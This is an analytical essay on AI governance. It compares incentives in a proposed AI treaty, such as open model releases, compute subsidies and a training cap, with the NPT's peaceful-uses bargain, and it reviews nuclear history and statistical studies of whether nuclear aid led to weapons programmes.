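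A treaty on AI would have an advantage here, because chip-making is so concentrated that an embargo could hurt outsiders from the first day, before most of the world had joined. The chip-making countries would lose sales, though, so other members might have to compensate them. Barrett also warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that strong trade restrictions may lack legitimacy as well as credibility. States that remember the unequal terms of the NPT could well object to a chip embargo on those grounds.

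### Parts of the offer that outsiders can't download

The most promising members-only benefit is the hardware to run the model. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, point out that even the best model is useless to a country without the computing power to run it. They were writing about the United States and China, but the point applies more strongly to a poor country that can't afford the 64 accelerators K3 needs.

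Suppose a model is worth 10 to a state with enough machines to run it and 4 to the same state without them. If only members get the machines, joining yields 10 − 2 = 8 and staying out yields 4. A better model now strengthens the inducement because it makes the members-only machines more valuable. If it is worth 20 with the machines and 8 without, joining yields 20 − 2 = 18 and staying out yields 8, so the advantage of joining rises from 4 to 10.

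The hardware could be chips in the country itself or computing time at a data centre elsewhere. Dennis and colleagues note that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw cloud access. Subsidies could matter a lot to poor users. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues put moderate use of a leading paid model at about $18 a month, which was 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. But prices were falling quickly, and the subsidy becomes a weaker reason to join as they fall.

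Help with adapting the model is a second possible reward for joining, and it has precedents. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons supports its members' peaceful uses of chemistry. The sponsors of an AI treaty could reserve their engineers for members, but the results might still spread. If the engineers publish a model they have tuned to Swahili for Kenya, Tanzania can download it too. But work on Kenya's tax code would be little use to Tanzania, so the sponsors could publish it without rewarding a neighbour that stayed out.

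Early access would reward joining only if it began well before the public release. Suppose the model's value of 10 comes at 2 a year for five years, until something better replaces it. If members can use it a year before the weights come out, outsiders get only 8, which is also what members get after the cost of the cap. Joining would then be no better than staying out, but an eighteen-month head start would leave outsiders with 7. Members would have to use the model on the sponsors' servers during this time, because weights given to dozens of governments would probably leak. The delay would also allow more testing before an irreversible release. But the reward for joining would then be temporary access to a closed model, since everyone would eventually get the open one.

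### Promising a series of releases

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, analyses whether a leader can keep a laggard out of a race by continuing to share technology. In its game, two rival states can do AI research, which produces discoveries at random and sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. One discovery, nobody knows which, will give the first state to reach it a large and lasting advantage. The states can make a deal in which the laggard stops its research and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. If either breaks the deal, they go back to racing.

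Sharing technology can work where cash payments fail. If the leader only paid cash, its lead would keep growing until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader could then stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Sharing keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to start racing again. The deal can hold even if the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, provided the leader hands something over on a fixed schedule and other conditions are met.

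This deal depends on the laggard being a credible rival. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, it holds only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing. A country with no frontier developer is much further behind and can't threaten to win the race, so the leader has no similar reason to keep its promise.

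The technology in the game also goes only to the state that has promised restraint. Stafford and Trager argue that limiting the spread of dangerous technologies preserves the value of sharing them in return for good behaviour. Publishing a model's weights would give the model even to states that had promised nothing.

### Sharing can also speed up a race

Strong releases could also tempt some recipients to compete. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary draft, examines such competition between two states. Each tries to be the first to use a technology that would give it a decisive advantage. Each has one of three levels of knowledge and advances by chance. At the top level, the technology is safe and always works. Below that level, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The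 more powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

Each state's payoff is 0 for winning, −1 for a disaster and −e for losing, where e is a number between 0 and 1 called enmity. A laggard with low enmity or very weak technology prefers to wait but starts taking risks if it catches up, so helping it makes the race more dangerous. A laggard with high enmity and fairly good technology takes risks while it is behind and becomes more careful if it catches up, so helping it makes the race safer.

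In one of the paper's calculations, using the most powerful version carries an 11% risk of disaster and using a weaker version carries a 1% risk. The outcome depends on enmity multiplied by the performance of the basic technology (roughly, its chance of settling the race in a single attempt). If the product is 0.02 or less, both states can wait until the technology is safe. Somewhat above that, a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one, and at high values an uneven race is more dangerous. These results are best cases, because the calculation uses the safest outcome when several are stable.

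They suspect that greater openness could increase risk dramatically by giving a chance to laggards who had none, and that having more competitors would make each less willing to wait. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural support for the worry about laggards. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Their behaviour is weak evidence of how governments would act, but it matches the game's account of a frustrated laggard.

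Sharing may also have a calming effect. Dennis and colleagues argue that it can make losing a race less harmful, which in the game means lower enmity, and this never increases the risk of disaster. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the recipient. Most developing countries have no plans for a decisive advantage over anyone, and a model that helps their clinics won't change that. A middle power with a hostile neighbour and a few thousand chips is a harder case, especially outside the treaty, where no inspector would see what it did with the model. This is another reason to set the release ceiling well below the frontier.

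### What members keep if they cheat

The provider of a hosted model can cut a government off, which makes an offer of access worth less. If access is worth 10 but the government sees a 40% chance of losing it before getting any benefit, the offer is worth only 6. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so this risk doesn't reduce their value.

Because the release is permanent, the model also can't be withdrawn to punish a state that cheats. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a treaty must enforce compliance as well as participation. Releasing the model only after enough states have joined does nothing to enforce compliance. A state might sign because it has a one-in-four chance of triggering a release worth 10. After the release, it keeps the model even if it cheats to avoid the remaining burden of the cap, so only S and p give it a reason to comply.

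Spreading the reward over time would help somewhat. Suppose the parties publish a model each year for ten years, each worth 1 to a state, and the cap leaves a state worse off by 0.2 a year. If the next release depends on enough members still complying, a state has a reason to comply each year as long as there is more than a 20% chance that its own compliance will decide whether the release happens. A state that cheats keeps the old models but may lose the new ones. But the parties can't withhold an open model from one state alone. To punish a single cheat, they would have to cancel the release for everybody, including members that had kept every promise, and few governments would believe that threat.

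Treaty members could respond to cheating more precisely by withholding chips, cloud time or engineers. The members of the chemical weapons treaty, for instance, suspended some of Syria's rights and privileges after it used chemical weapons. Under an AI treaty, a country that cheated could lose its next shipment of chips but keep the model its hospitals already use. This would be less cruel than switching off a hosted service, so the threat might be more believable.

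The recipients would still have to trust the sponsors to deliver. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023, so governments have good reason to doubt a promise of years of subsidised computing. If the sponsors did keep paying, they would gain leverage over the recipients, much as countries that supplied nuclear aid did by providing reactors and fuel.

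## How the nuclear treaty's peaceful-uses promise worked out

The NPT has promised states a benefit in return for restraint since 1970, which makes it the longest trial of the bargain these AI proposals are modeled on. The idea behind that bargain and some of its problems are older than the treaty.

### Atoms for Peace

American officials first tried to transfer dangerous nuclear work from national governments to an international authority. They proposed this in the Baruch Plan of 1946, but the Soviet Union refused. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons about AI. One explanation she reports for the refusal is that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance.

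On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that governments with nuclear material give some of it to a new international agency, which would store it and distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. Its pool of donated material stayed small because suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. The United States signed cooperation agreements with dozens of countries and sold or gave many of them research reactors. At a 1955 conference in Geneva, scientists published much that had been secret, including the chemistry for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel.

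*Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* describes Atoms for Peace as a grand bargain in which nations accepted oversight and limits on weapons in exchange for nuclear technology and expertise. It was also a Cold War strategy for spreading American influence. The paper credits the programme with helping to create the IAEA and the norms of nuclear trade, but adds that it sped up the spread of weapons in some cases. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* reports that many countries were planning or building plants that could make bomb fuel, and that trade under the programme accelerated this. Statisticians have since tested whether nuclear aid made weapons programmes more common overall.

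Suppliers provided most of this early help before there was a treaty they could tie it to. By 1968 they had been shipping reactors for over a decade, often on loose terms, and they could not renegotiate the deals for reactors already delivered. Companies that publish strong open models today are creating the same problem for the drafters of any AI treaty.

### What Article IV obliges suppliers to do

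Governments negotiated the NPT mainly in Geneva between 1965 and 1968. The treaty would let five states keep nuclear weapons and forbid them to all others, who wanted assurance that they would not also fall behind in civilian technology. West Germany and Italy had nuclear industries to protect, while Mexico and other developing countries wanted help. The matching drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union presented in August 1967 recognised a right to peaceful nuclear energy but offered little sharing beyond an exchange of information. Mexico pressed for a duty to assist. The final text, which the General Assembly voted on in June 1968, extended the exchange to equipment and materials and added a phrase about the needs of developing areas.

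The first of Article IV's two paragraphs protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination. They must comply with Articles I and II, which forbid them to spread or acquire nuclear weapons. The paragraph only confirmed a freedom that states already had, and permission to use AI models trained below the compute cap would do the same.

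The promise is in the second paragraph. All parties undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to do so must help develop peaceful applications, especially in non-nuclear member states. The drafters did not specify a sum of money, a list of goods or a deadline, and they set up no tribunal to hear complaints. A supplier that refuses to sell a reactor to a particular country can say the exchange was not possible. Article III also requires suppliers to make sure the nuclear material involved comes under IAEA inspection. The Zangger Committee, a group of exporting states that works out which goods this covers, considers the requirement vital to keeping trade peaceful.

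The Article IV promise was therefore real but almost unenforceable, and Miotti's one-sentence benefit clause for AI is weaker still.

The treaty also contains a forgotten second offer. In the 1960s engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and free trapped gas. A device that could do this was also a bomb, so under Article V the nuclear powers would provide the explosions as a low-cost service without handing over the device. No non-nuclear state ever received one, because the technique proved dirty and uneconomic. Still, when peaceful and military uses required the same device, the drafters of the NPT chose to offer supervised access to it. A hosted AI model would follow that precedent more closely than an open one.

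### India's test and the suppliers' club

Canada agreed in 1956 to build India a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. No inspections verified this, since the IAEA did not yet exist. Indian engineers then used published chemistry to build their own plant for separating plutonium from the reactor's used fuel.

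On 18 May 1974, India set off a nuclear device made with that plutonium. The government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied having broken its promise. India had never signed the NPT, so the test did not violate that treaty. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation within days.

The main suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the following year and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their common export rules, published in 1978, called for restraint in selling the two technologies that can produce bomb material: enrichment, which concentrates the fissile part of uranium, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium. That year, France backed out of a contract to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant.

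These controls were a sensible response to what had happened, but they changed the bargain for countries that had already accepted it. Those countries had signed up for the fullest possible exchange, and now a group that few of them belonged to was deciding how much would be exchanged. An AI treaty could easily repeat this. The parties might promise a series of open models and then lower the release ceiling after a frightening incident. Even if that were the right decision, the recipients would have grounds to say that the rich countries had changed the terms after the recipients had signed.

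India's case also shows how long outsiders could benefit from nuclear trade. A country could stay out of the NPT and still buy a reactor, as long as it accepted inspections of that reactor alone. American companies built two power reactors at Tarapur in India, which started up in 1969. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not make its members demand inspections of everything nuclear in the buyer's territory until 1992, and it exempted India from that rule in 2008. Russia told the 2026 NPT Review Conference that it was building more than twenty power reactors abroad, four of them in India (*Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*). The IAEA's aid programme is also open to all of the agency's members, including Pakistan, which never signed the NPT. So the peaceful-uses promise also had a free-rider problem, which suppliers only partly fixed. India, Pakistan and Israel, the outsiders whose membership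 would have mattered most, never joined.

### Iran and the right to enrich

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level. Enriching it to 4% takes roughly three-quarters of the work of reaching 90%, because there is so much unwanted uranium-238 to remove at the start. A country with a civilian enrichment plant is therefore much nearer to a bomb than a country that buys its fuel.

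The NPT does not mention enrichment or set any limit on it. Iran, a party from the start, holds that enrichment is part of the production that Article IV protects. Iran also has some practical reason to want its own centrifuges. In the 1970s it bought an indirect 10% share in a French-led enrichment plant, but after the 1979 revolution it never got the uranium.

But Iran also hid part of its programme. After an opposition group exposed secret work in 2002, the IAEA found that Iran had violated its obligations, as Wasil and colleagues recount. From 2006, the UN Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, and imposed sanctions. In a 2015 deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and accept close inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018. Iran at first kept to the terms, then gradually abandoned them, and by 2021 it was enriching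 to 60%.

American officials argue that Article IV grants no specific right to enrich and does not protect a state that breaks its other obligations. Iran's mission to the UN said in May 2026 that there was legally no limit on the level of enrichment under IAEA supervision, TRT World reported. Russia's Kondratenkov told the Review Conference the same, although Russia had voted for the Security Council's demands. Judging by the treaty's text alone, Iran and Russia have the stronger argument about levels. Iran's case is weaker on its own conduct, because the right covers only peaceful purposes and its secrecy is hard to explain if its purpose was peaceful.

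The dispute has since turned into war. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) reports that Israel and the United States struck Iran's enrichment sites, which were under IAEA inspection, in June 2025, and that more strikes followed between February and April 2026. As a result, the agency lost track of Iran's nuclear material, including over 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

A benefit clause for AI would need to be much clearer about what it permits. The phrase "peaceful purposes" allowed India to describe a nuclear explosion as peaceful and Iran to describe enrichment to 60% the same way. A cap in FLOP is more precise because it is a number. But a clause that promised an inalienable right to "adapt" open models would lead to the same kind of dispute, because a ministry could adapt a model to work in Swahili or to find flaws in power-grid software, and the techniques overlap.

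### Supplying the fuel without the factory

If a country wants enrichment only because it fears losing its fuel supply, others can guarantee that supply. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, offered the IAEA $50 million towards a reserve of reactor fuel, provided that governments added $100 million. They did, and the reserve, in Kazakhstan, received its uranium in 2019. It can hold 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill the core of one large reactor. A member state can buy from it at market prices if its normal supply fails for reasons other than technical or commercial problems and the IAEA has no open questions about its compliance.

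No country asked the IAEA's fuel bank for uranium in its first years, and no state is known to have given up an enrichment plan because of it. The lack of requests doesn't prove that the bank failed, since a backup supply can be useful even if no one draws on it. Several developing countries on the IAEA's board abstained when it approved the bank in 2010. They feared that a guaranteed supply would become an argument against their right to make fuel, even though the bank's rules leave that right intact.

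The fear persisted at the Review Conference in May 2026, where the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) claimed a sovereign right to the full national fuel cycle and urged caution on fuel-supply guarantees. The movement is a bloc of mostly developing countries, and few of its members have any plans to enrich uranium. They defend the right anyway, which is a reason to doubt that a country with no AI industry would give up training large models for little in return. An open model resembles supplied fuel because the recipient gets a finished product without having to make it, but the cap would take away the recipient's ability to train large models of its own.

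States do sometimes renounce a capability they could have developed when a supplier offers a large enough benefit. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, in an agreement that opened the way to American nuclear technology, and it went on to buy four power reactors from South Korea. It also secured the right to ask for new terms if the United States offered a neighbour a better deal. But what it got was worth tens of billions of dollars and came with decades of support, which is a much larger inducement than a file that anyone can download.

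### How the recipients judge it

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme is the easiest part of the Article IV promise to measure. It pays for training, equipment and expert visits, mostly in health and farming. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) gives a target of €96 million for that year's contributions to the main fund, of which members paid €91.2 million, or 95%. With other donations and income, the programme had €135.4 million. According to a statement by the IAEA's Director General, it supported 151 countries and territories. The average was therefore about €900,000 each, which would pay for a good deal of cancer training but only a very small share of the cost of a power station.

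| Year | Target for the main fund (€m) | Paid (€m) | Share of target paid | Donations outside the fund (€m) | Total resources (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 69.8 | 65.6 | 94.1% | 11.9 | 78.9 |
| 2016 | 84.5 | 79.0 | 93.5% | 18.7 | 101.6 |
| 2019 | 86.2 | 82.2 | 95.4% | 12.3 | 95.1 |
| 2020 | 88.1 | 81.4 | 92.4% | 44.1 | 129.1 |
| 2021 | 89.6 | 85.5 | 95.5% | 23.5 | 110.0 |
| 2024 | 96.0 | 91.2 | 95.0% | 34.1 | 135.4 |

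Donors have mostly paid what they agreed to, and members never fell below 92% of the target in those ten years. But they agreed to rather little. Payments to the main fund rose by 15% between 2016 and 2024, while prices in the euro area rose by about a quarter. Donations outside the fund made up the difference, but they vary a lot from year to year, and donors can choose what their money is spent on.

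The Non-Aligned Movement wants a higher target so that the agency can carry out projects it has approved but can't fund. It is angrier about export controls by groups that exclude developing countries, and it calls on the conference to reject any restriction on exchanging what is needed for peaceful nuclear energy. China takes the same side, though it is a nuclear supplier and has nuclear weapons. Shen (2026), in *Statement by Amb. SHEN Jian of the People's Republic of China*, told the conference that countries had long used non-proliferation as a pretext for restricting normal cooperation, and asked for "adequate and predictable" money for technical cooperation.

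Even so, developing countries remain interested in the technology. The *Statement of the G-77 and China* (2026), delivered to the IAEA's board in June, still calls nuclear power an important option for developing countries with growing energy needs.

The suppliers dispute most of the criticism. The United Kingdom's *National Statement for Main Committee 3* (2026) says that safeguards and export controls "are not obstacles" and that they create the trust without which nobody would sell or finance nuclear technology. Britain reported giving the IAEA more than £25 million beyond its regular dues since 2022. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, put contributions from the EU and its members at over €26 million in 2025. New Zealand, which sells no reactors, agrees in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026) that peaceful uses continue to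 bring "tangible benefits". But Britain acknowledged that the growing list of unfunded projects was a sign of strain on the agency.

The British defence has some merit. A bank would hardly lend billions for a reactor if it expected sanctions to stop the fuel, and suppliers would sell less if each sale risked another test like India's in 1974. The largest deliveries also bypass the IAEA. Russia, by Kondratenkov's count, has trained over 5,000 operators for the plants it is building abroad. These are commercial deals, though, and mostly go to countries that can pay or borrow. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, counts 32 countries with nuclear power plants. Two of them, India and Pakistan, are outside the NPT, so about one NPT party in six has such plants. For the other parties, many of which never wanted a reactor, the peaceful-uses promise has meant isotopes, seed breeding and training courses.

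The Review Conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, for reasons other than aid. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused it and wanted the attacks on its facilities condemned. Many states were also unhappy that the nuclear powers had removed firm commitments on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the United States and Iran accused each other of violating the treaty. In April, Iran's delegation had already complained that the United States was forcing it to "fully abandon" its right to the fuel cycle, in a statement published by the Permanent Mission of Iran to the United Nations (2026). Diplomats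 could tolerate a shortfall in aid, so the most divisive part of Article IV was the right to make one's own fuel.

Rauf regards a different exchange as the core of the NPT, in which most states gave up the bomb and the five nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. If he is right, even perfect delivery of reactors and training would not have satisfied the non-nuclear states. Free open models might likewise fail to resolve the grievance that American and Chinese companies keep their strongest models to themselves.

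### Where the comparison breaks

Inspectors can count nuclear material. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, could be enough for a bomb, and it checks each country's records against the material physically there. If 10 kilograms are missing, somebody has to explain where they went. Inspectors can't account for published model weights this way. A thousand copies pose the same kind of danger as one, so finding and deleting 999 of them achieves nothing.

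Chips are more like uranium, which is why the treaty proposals count them. CNAS recommends nuclear controls as a template for governing hardware, and they fit that purpose reasonably well. But Hatz reports that other researchers have noted two limits: chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and the release of trained weights, which has no direct nuclear parallel, could undermine controls that depend on hardware.

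Suppliers can also withhold nuclear goods after the first delivery, because a reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two. The United States used this leverage against India. Congress passed a law in 1978 requiring foreign buyers to accept full inspections, and a few years later the United States stopped shipping fuel to India's Tarapur plant, despite a contract that ran until 1993. France took over the supply. Model weights keep working without further deliveries, so their supplier has no such leverage.

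Suppliers have sometimes taken back nuclear material they provided, which is impossible with published model weights. China once provided Ghana and Nigeria with small research reactors that ran on bomb-grade uranium. Experts later decided that this was unwise, and in 2017 and 2018 the two countries switched their reactors to safer fuel and returned the old fuel to China.

The closest parallel in nuclear history to publishing model weights is the release of plutonium chemistry at Geneva in 1955. No one could withdraw the information, and India used it. But the chemistry was harmless without a reactor to make the plutonium and a shielded plant to process it, both large and expensive, whereas a released model needs only enough chips to run it.

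Developing countries complain that suppliers under Article IV refuse, delay and attach political conditions. Open models would avoid this problem, because a supplier can't withhold a model or attach new conditions once a government has downloaded it. Stauffacher's demand for early access, which was very hard to meet with reactors, is easy to meet with model weights. But access to hardware would still be subject to political conditions. A country that needed permission from Washington and Beijing to import chips would be in much the same position as one that needs the Nuclear Suppliers Group's approval for centrifuge parts.

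A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that a sharp line separates peaceful from military uses of nuclear technology, but not helpful from harmful AI. Its reason for the nuclear line is that a power plant can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. Iran's centrifuges suggest that this line is less sharp than the article claims, but inspectors can still measure whether uranium is enriched to 4% or 90%, and almost no civilian user needs 90%.

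Hatz and her co-author make a related objection to any grand bargain on AI, which would trade access for restrictions on dangerous uses. They argue that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material and that it is very difficult at present to verify that an advanced system is safe. A compute cap would set a numerical limit, but compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. O'Keefe, who models his own proposal on Atoms for Peace, concedes that AI chips have far more benign uses than highly enriched uranium. States that accepted a cap would therefore give up more than the nuclear weapons that non-nuclear states gave up under the NPT, because they could not train large models for any purpose, including medicine.

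Hatz and her co-author suggest capability triggers instead. Developers and governments agree in advance which abilities would be too dangerous, such as substantial help with a biological weapon. Evaluators test each model for these abilities, and development continues unless a test finds one, in which case the agreed restrictions apply. Hatz and her co-author call these "if-then commitments" and think they could allow wider cooperation than limits on hardware, because everyone would have the same safety standards.

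Capability triggers are attractive for a release ceiling because the parties could refuse to publish a model that failed the tests, however little compute it had taken, and publish a harmless one that had taken more. But nobody can recall an open model, so the tests are only useful before release, and evaluators would have to judge what the model could do after strangers had spent months modifying it. Triggers also don't remove the difficulty of verification that Hatz and her co-author raise, since somebody still has to run the tests and other governments have to believe the results. A treaty could reasonably cap compute for training and use capability tests for release.

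AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* warns that the whole analogy inflates hopes of controlling the spread of models. That is correct for published weights. Hatz answers that a precedent's failures can be useful because they show what not to copy. Negotiators who used the NPT this way would notice that its benefit clause had no budget, that countries outside the treaty could buy much of what it promised, and that suppliers narrowed the offer after others had signed.

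## Statistical studies of nuclear aid, treaty membership and weapons programmes

Almost every state accepted the NPT's bargain, but not necessarily because of the promised technology. Many did not want a bomb, and others signed because a superpower pressed them to. Political scientists have tried to separate these motives by comparing many countries over many years, and have used similar data to study whether civilian nuclear aid led to weapons programmes.

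### Why states joined

So few states remain outside the NPT that comparing members with outsiders reveals little. The dates of joining vary much more. Ireland ratified in 1968, West Germany in 1975, Japan in 1976, Argentina in 1995 and Cuba in 2002. A statistician can treat each year a state spends outside the treaty as a chance to join, and look for factors that made joining more likely. *Leaders and laggards* (Way and Sasikumar 2004) examines when and why countries sign and, like several later accounts, emphasises security and economic concerns.

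A wish for reactors would be one such economic concern, but its effect is hard to isolate. Argentina and Brazil stayed out of the treaty for more than twenty years, then joined within six years of the suppliers' 1992 decision to require full inspections. The timing suggests that the promised benefit drew them in, but by then both countries had also replaced their military governments and wound down their nuclear rivalry, and either change might have been enough.

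A clean test would need suppliers to have offered different amounts of help to otherwise similar countries, but they favoured countries they had strategic reasons to help. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that suppliers mostly used them to strengthen allies and to court the enemies of their enemies. He found very little support for the rival explanation, based on non-proliferation norms.

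Counting agreements is a crude measure because one may cover a power station and another a few scholarships. The NPT also did not exist for the first twenty years of the data. Still, a large reward for good non-proliferation behaviour should have shown up in the data. A government could apparently get nuclear cooperation by being a useful ally, whether or not it had signed a treaty, so the free-rider problem arises here too.

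Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), argue that the nonproliferation bargain could not have worked without coercion. The United States and the Soviet Union had both seen how a new nuclear power upset relations within an alliance, so they colluded, like firms in a cartel, to stop more states from getting the bomb. Coercing every state would have been impractical, but most complied willingly in exchange for what the treaty offered, which left only a few holdouts to coerce. Coe and Vaynman collected data on how the superpowers reacted when a state failed to join or comply, and found that it fit their theory.

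These data are better evidence about the holdouts than about the willing majority, because a state that signed promptly and complied never provoked a reaction. They can't show whether the majority signed to get reactors, because they feared a neighbour's bomb, or because they gave up nothing by signing. If the theory also holds for AI, open models could help at most with the willing states. A country with thousands of chips and an ambitious government would need joint pressure from the United States and China.

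There is even less evidence about what keeps members in the treaty. According to an essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, written amid worry about Iran, another defection would be only the second in the treaty's history. That is too few cases to estimate how aid affects whether members leave.

### Whether membership changed what states did

Offering states an inducement to join a treaty makes sense only if joining changes their behaviour. A simple comparison of NPT members with non-members can't show whether it does, because a state that wants nuclear weapons has an obvious reason not to sign.

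Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu addressed this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate how willing it was to bind itself, and adjusted for this when comparing members with non-members. States that had ratified the NPT were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The correction is clever but can't be complete, since a government may readily sign treaties on trade and human rights and still want a bomb because of one hostile neighbour. Their result also covers the combined effect of membership, including inspections, pressure and benefits, so it doesn't show how much the benefits contributed.

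### Aid agreements and weapons programmes

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, used data on the same 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements to study what recipients did afterwards. Countries that had received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This held even for help that suppliers thought innocuous, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor. He argues that civilian help makes a weapons programme cheaper and more likely to succeed, so a government that later feels threatened is more tempted to start one. He also gives short histories of India and Pakistan, and concludes that "proliferation-proof" aid does not exist.

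Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) criticised Fuhrmann's findings in the same journal, in *Correspondence*, and Fuhrmann replied. Kroenig had earlier studied only "sensitive" assistance, meaning bomb designs or the technology for enrichment and reprocessing. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) found that states which received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. If sensitive transfers account for most of the risk, a supplier can keep training doctors and building power stations without adding much to it, but if Fuhrmann is right, that civilian aid is also dangerous.

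Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the part of the peaceful-uses promise that comes closest to a public good. States that received its aid on the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to have weapons programmes. This fits Kroenig's narrower account fairly well, since the finding concerns fuel-cycle aid and most of the agency's aid goes to health and farming. But governments propose these projects themselves, so a government with military plans could ask for the kind of aid it needed.

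### States that want weapons may seek aid

Countries that already want a bomb may be more likely to seek nuclear aid, which could undermine all of these findings. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 20 want a bomb, and half of those 20 will start a weapons programme whether or not anyone helps them. Sixteen of the 20 sign aid agreements, because reactors and trained physicists are useful to them, and so do 40 of the other 80. Eight of the 56 countries with agreements then start a weapons programme (14%), compared with two of the 44 without (under 5%). Aid appears to triple the risk, although it has no effect in this example.

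Researchers try to deal with this by counting only the aid that came before the weapons programme and by adjusting for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances. But a country can want weapons before it starts a weapons programme, so the order of events doesn't show that the aid led to the programme. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) describes how Sweden set up a nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s, before it had any serious weapons programme, partly to make plutonium for weapons as a by-product.

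Suppliers' choices about whom to help can also make aid look more or less dangerous than it is. If they help threatened allies, as Fuhrmann's work on suppliers suggests, an outside threat can lead to both the aid and the desire for a bomb, which might partly explain why he finds the strongest link among threatened states. If suppliers refuse countries they suspect of seeking a bomb, aid looks safer than it is. Miller found that the United States and others had tried to prevent power reactors in Libya and Iran but succeeded only in Libya, so he doubts that refusals distort the figures much.

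### Power stations and weapons programmes

Miller examined power reactors instead of agreements. For each country and year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether the country had a reactor running or under construction and whether it began to pursue nuclear weapons the following year. The numbers of new weapons programmes in the table are inferred from his percentages.

| Country's situation | Country-years | Weapons programmes begun | Yearly rate |
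|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor running | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor running | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor running or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

Countries with a working reactor started weapons programmes slightly less often than the rest. If reactors under construction count too, countries with a reactor started programmes at two and a half times the rate of those without, but that figure is based on four cases. A rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.8 to 8. One of the four is Iran, where the weapons programme began while reactor construction was halted during the war with Iraq. Without Iran, the result is no longer close to statistical significance.

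Countries that build power stations also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build anyway. Miller ran nine models, six of which adjusted for economic capacity or for politics and security. Seven of the nine gave a negative estimate for energy programmes, but none of the estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. In a model that adjusted for economic capacity, countries with a reactor running or under construction had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year, while industrial capacity multiplied the odds by more than seven.

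Among countries already pursuing nuclear weapons, those with a nuclear energy programme succeeded only slightly more often than those without. Four of the nine with a programme acquired weapons, compared with three of the eight without one. If North Korea, which briefly had power reactors under construction, is counted as having a programme, the figures become five of ten and two of seven.

Miller acknowledges that tests on such rare events have little statistical power, but replies that most of his estimates are small and negative, which a strong link would not produce. This is a fair argument against the old view that nuclear power stations lead naturally to bombs, but a weaker one against a moderate effect. Fifteen weapons programmes in half a century are too few to rule out a doubling of the risk, which would matter a great deal for a treaty.

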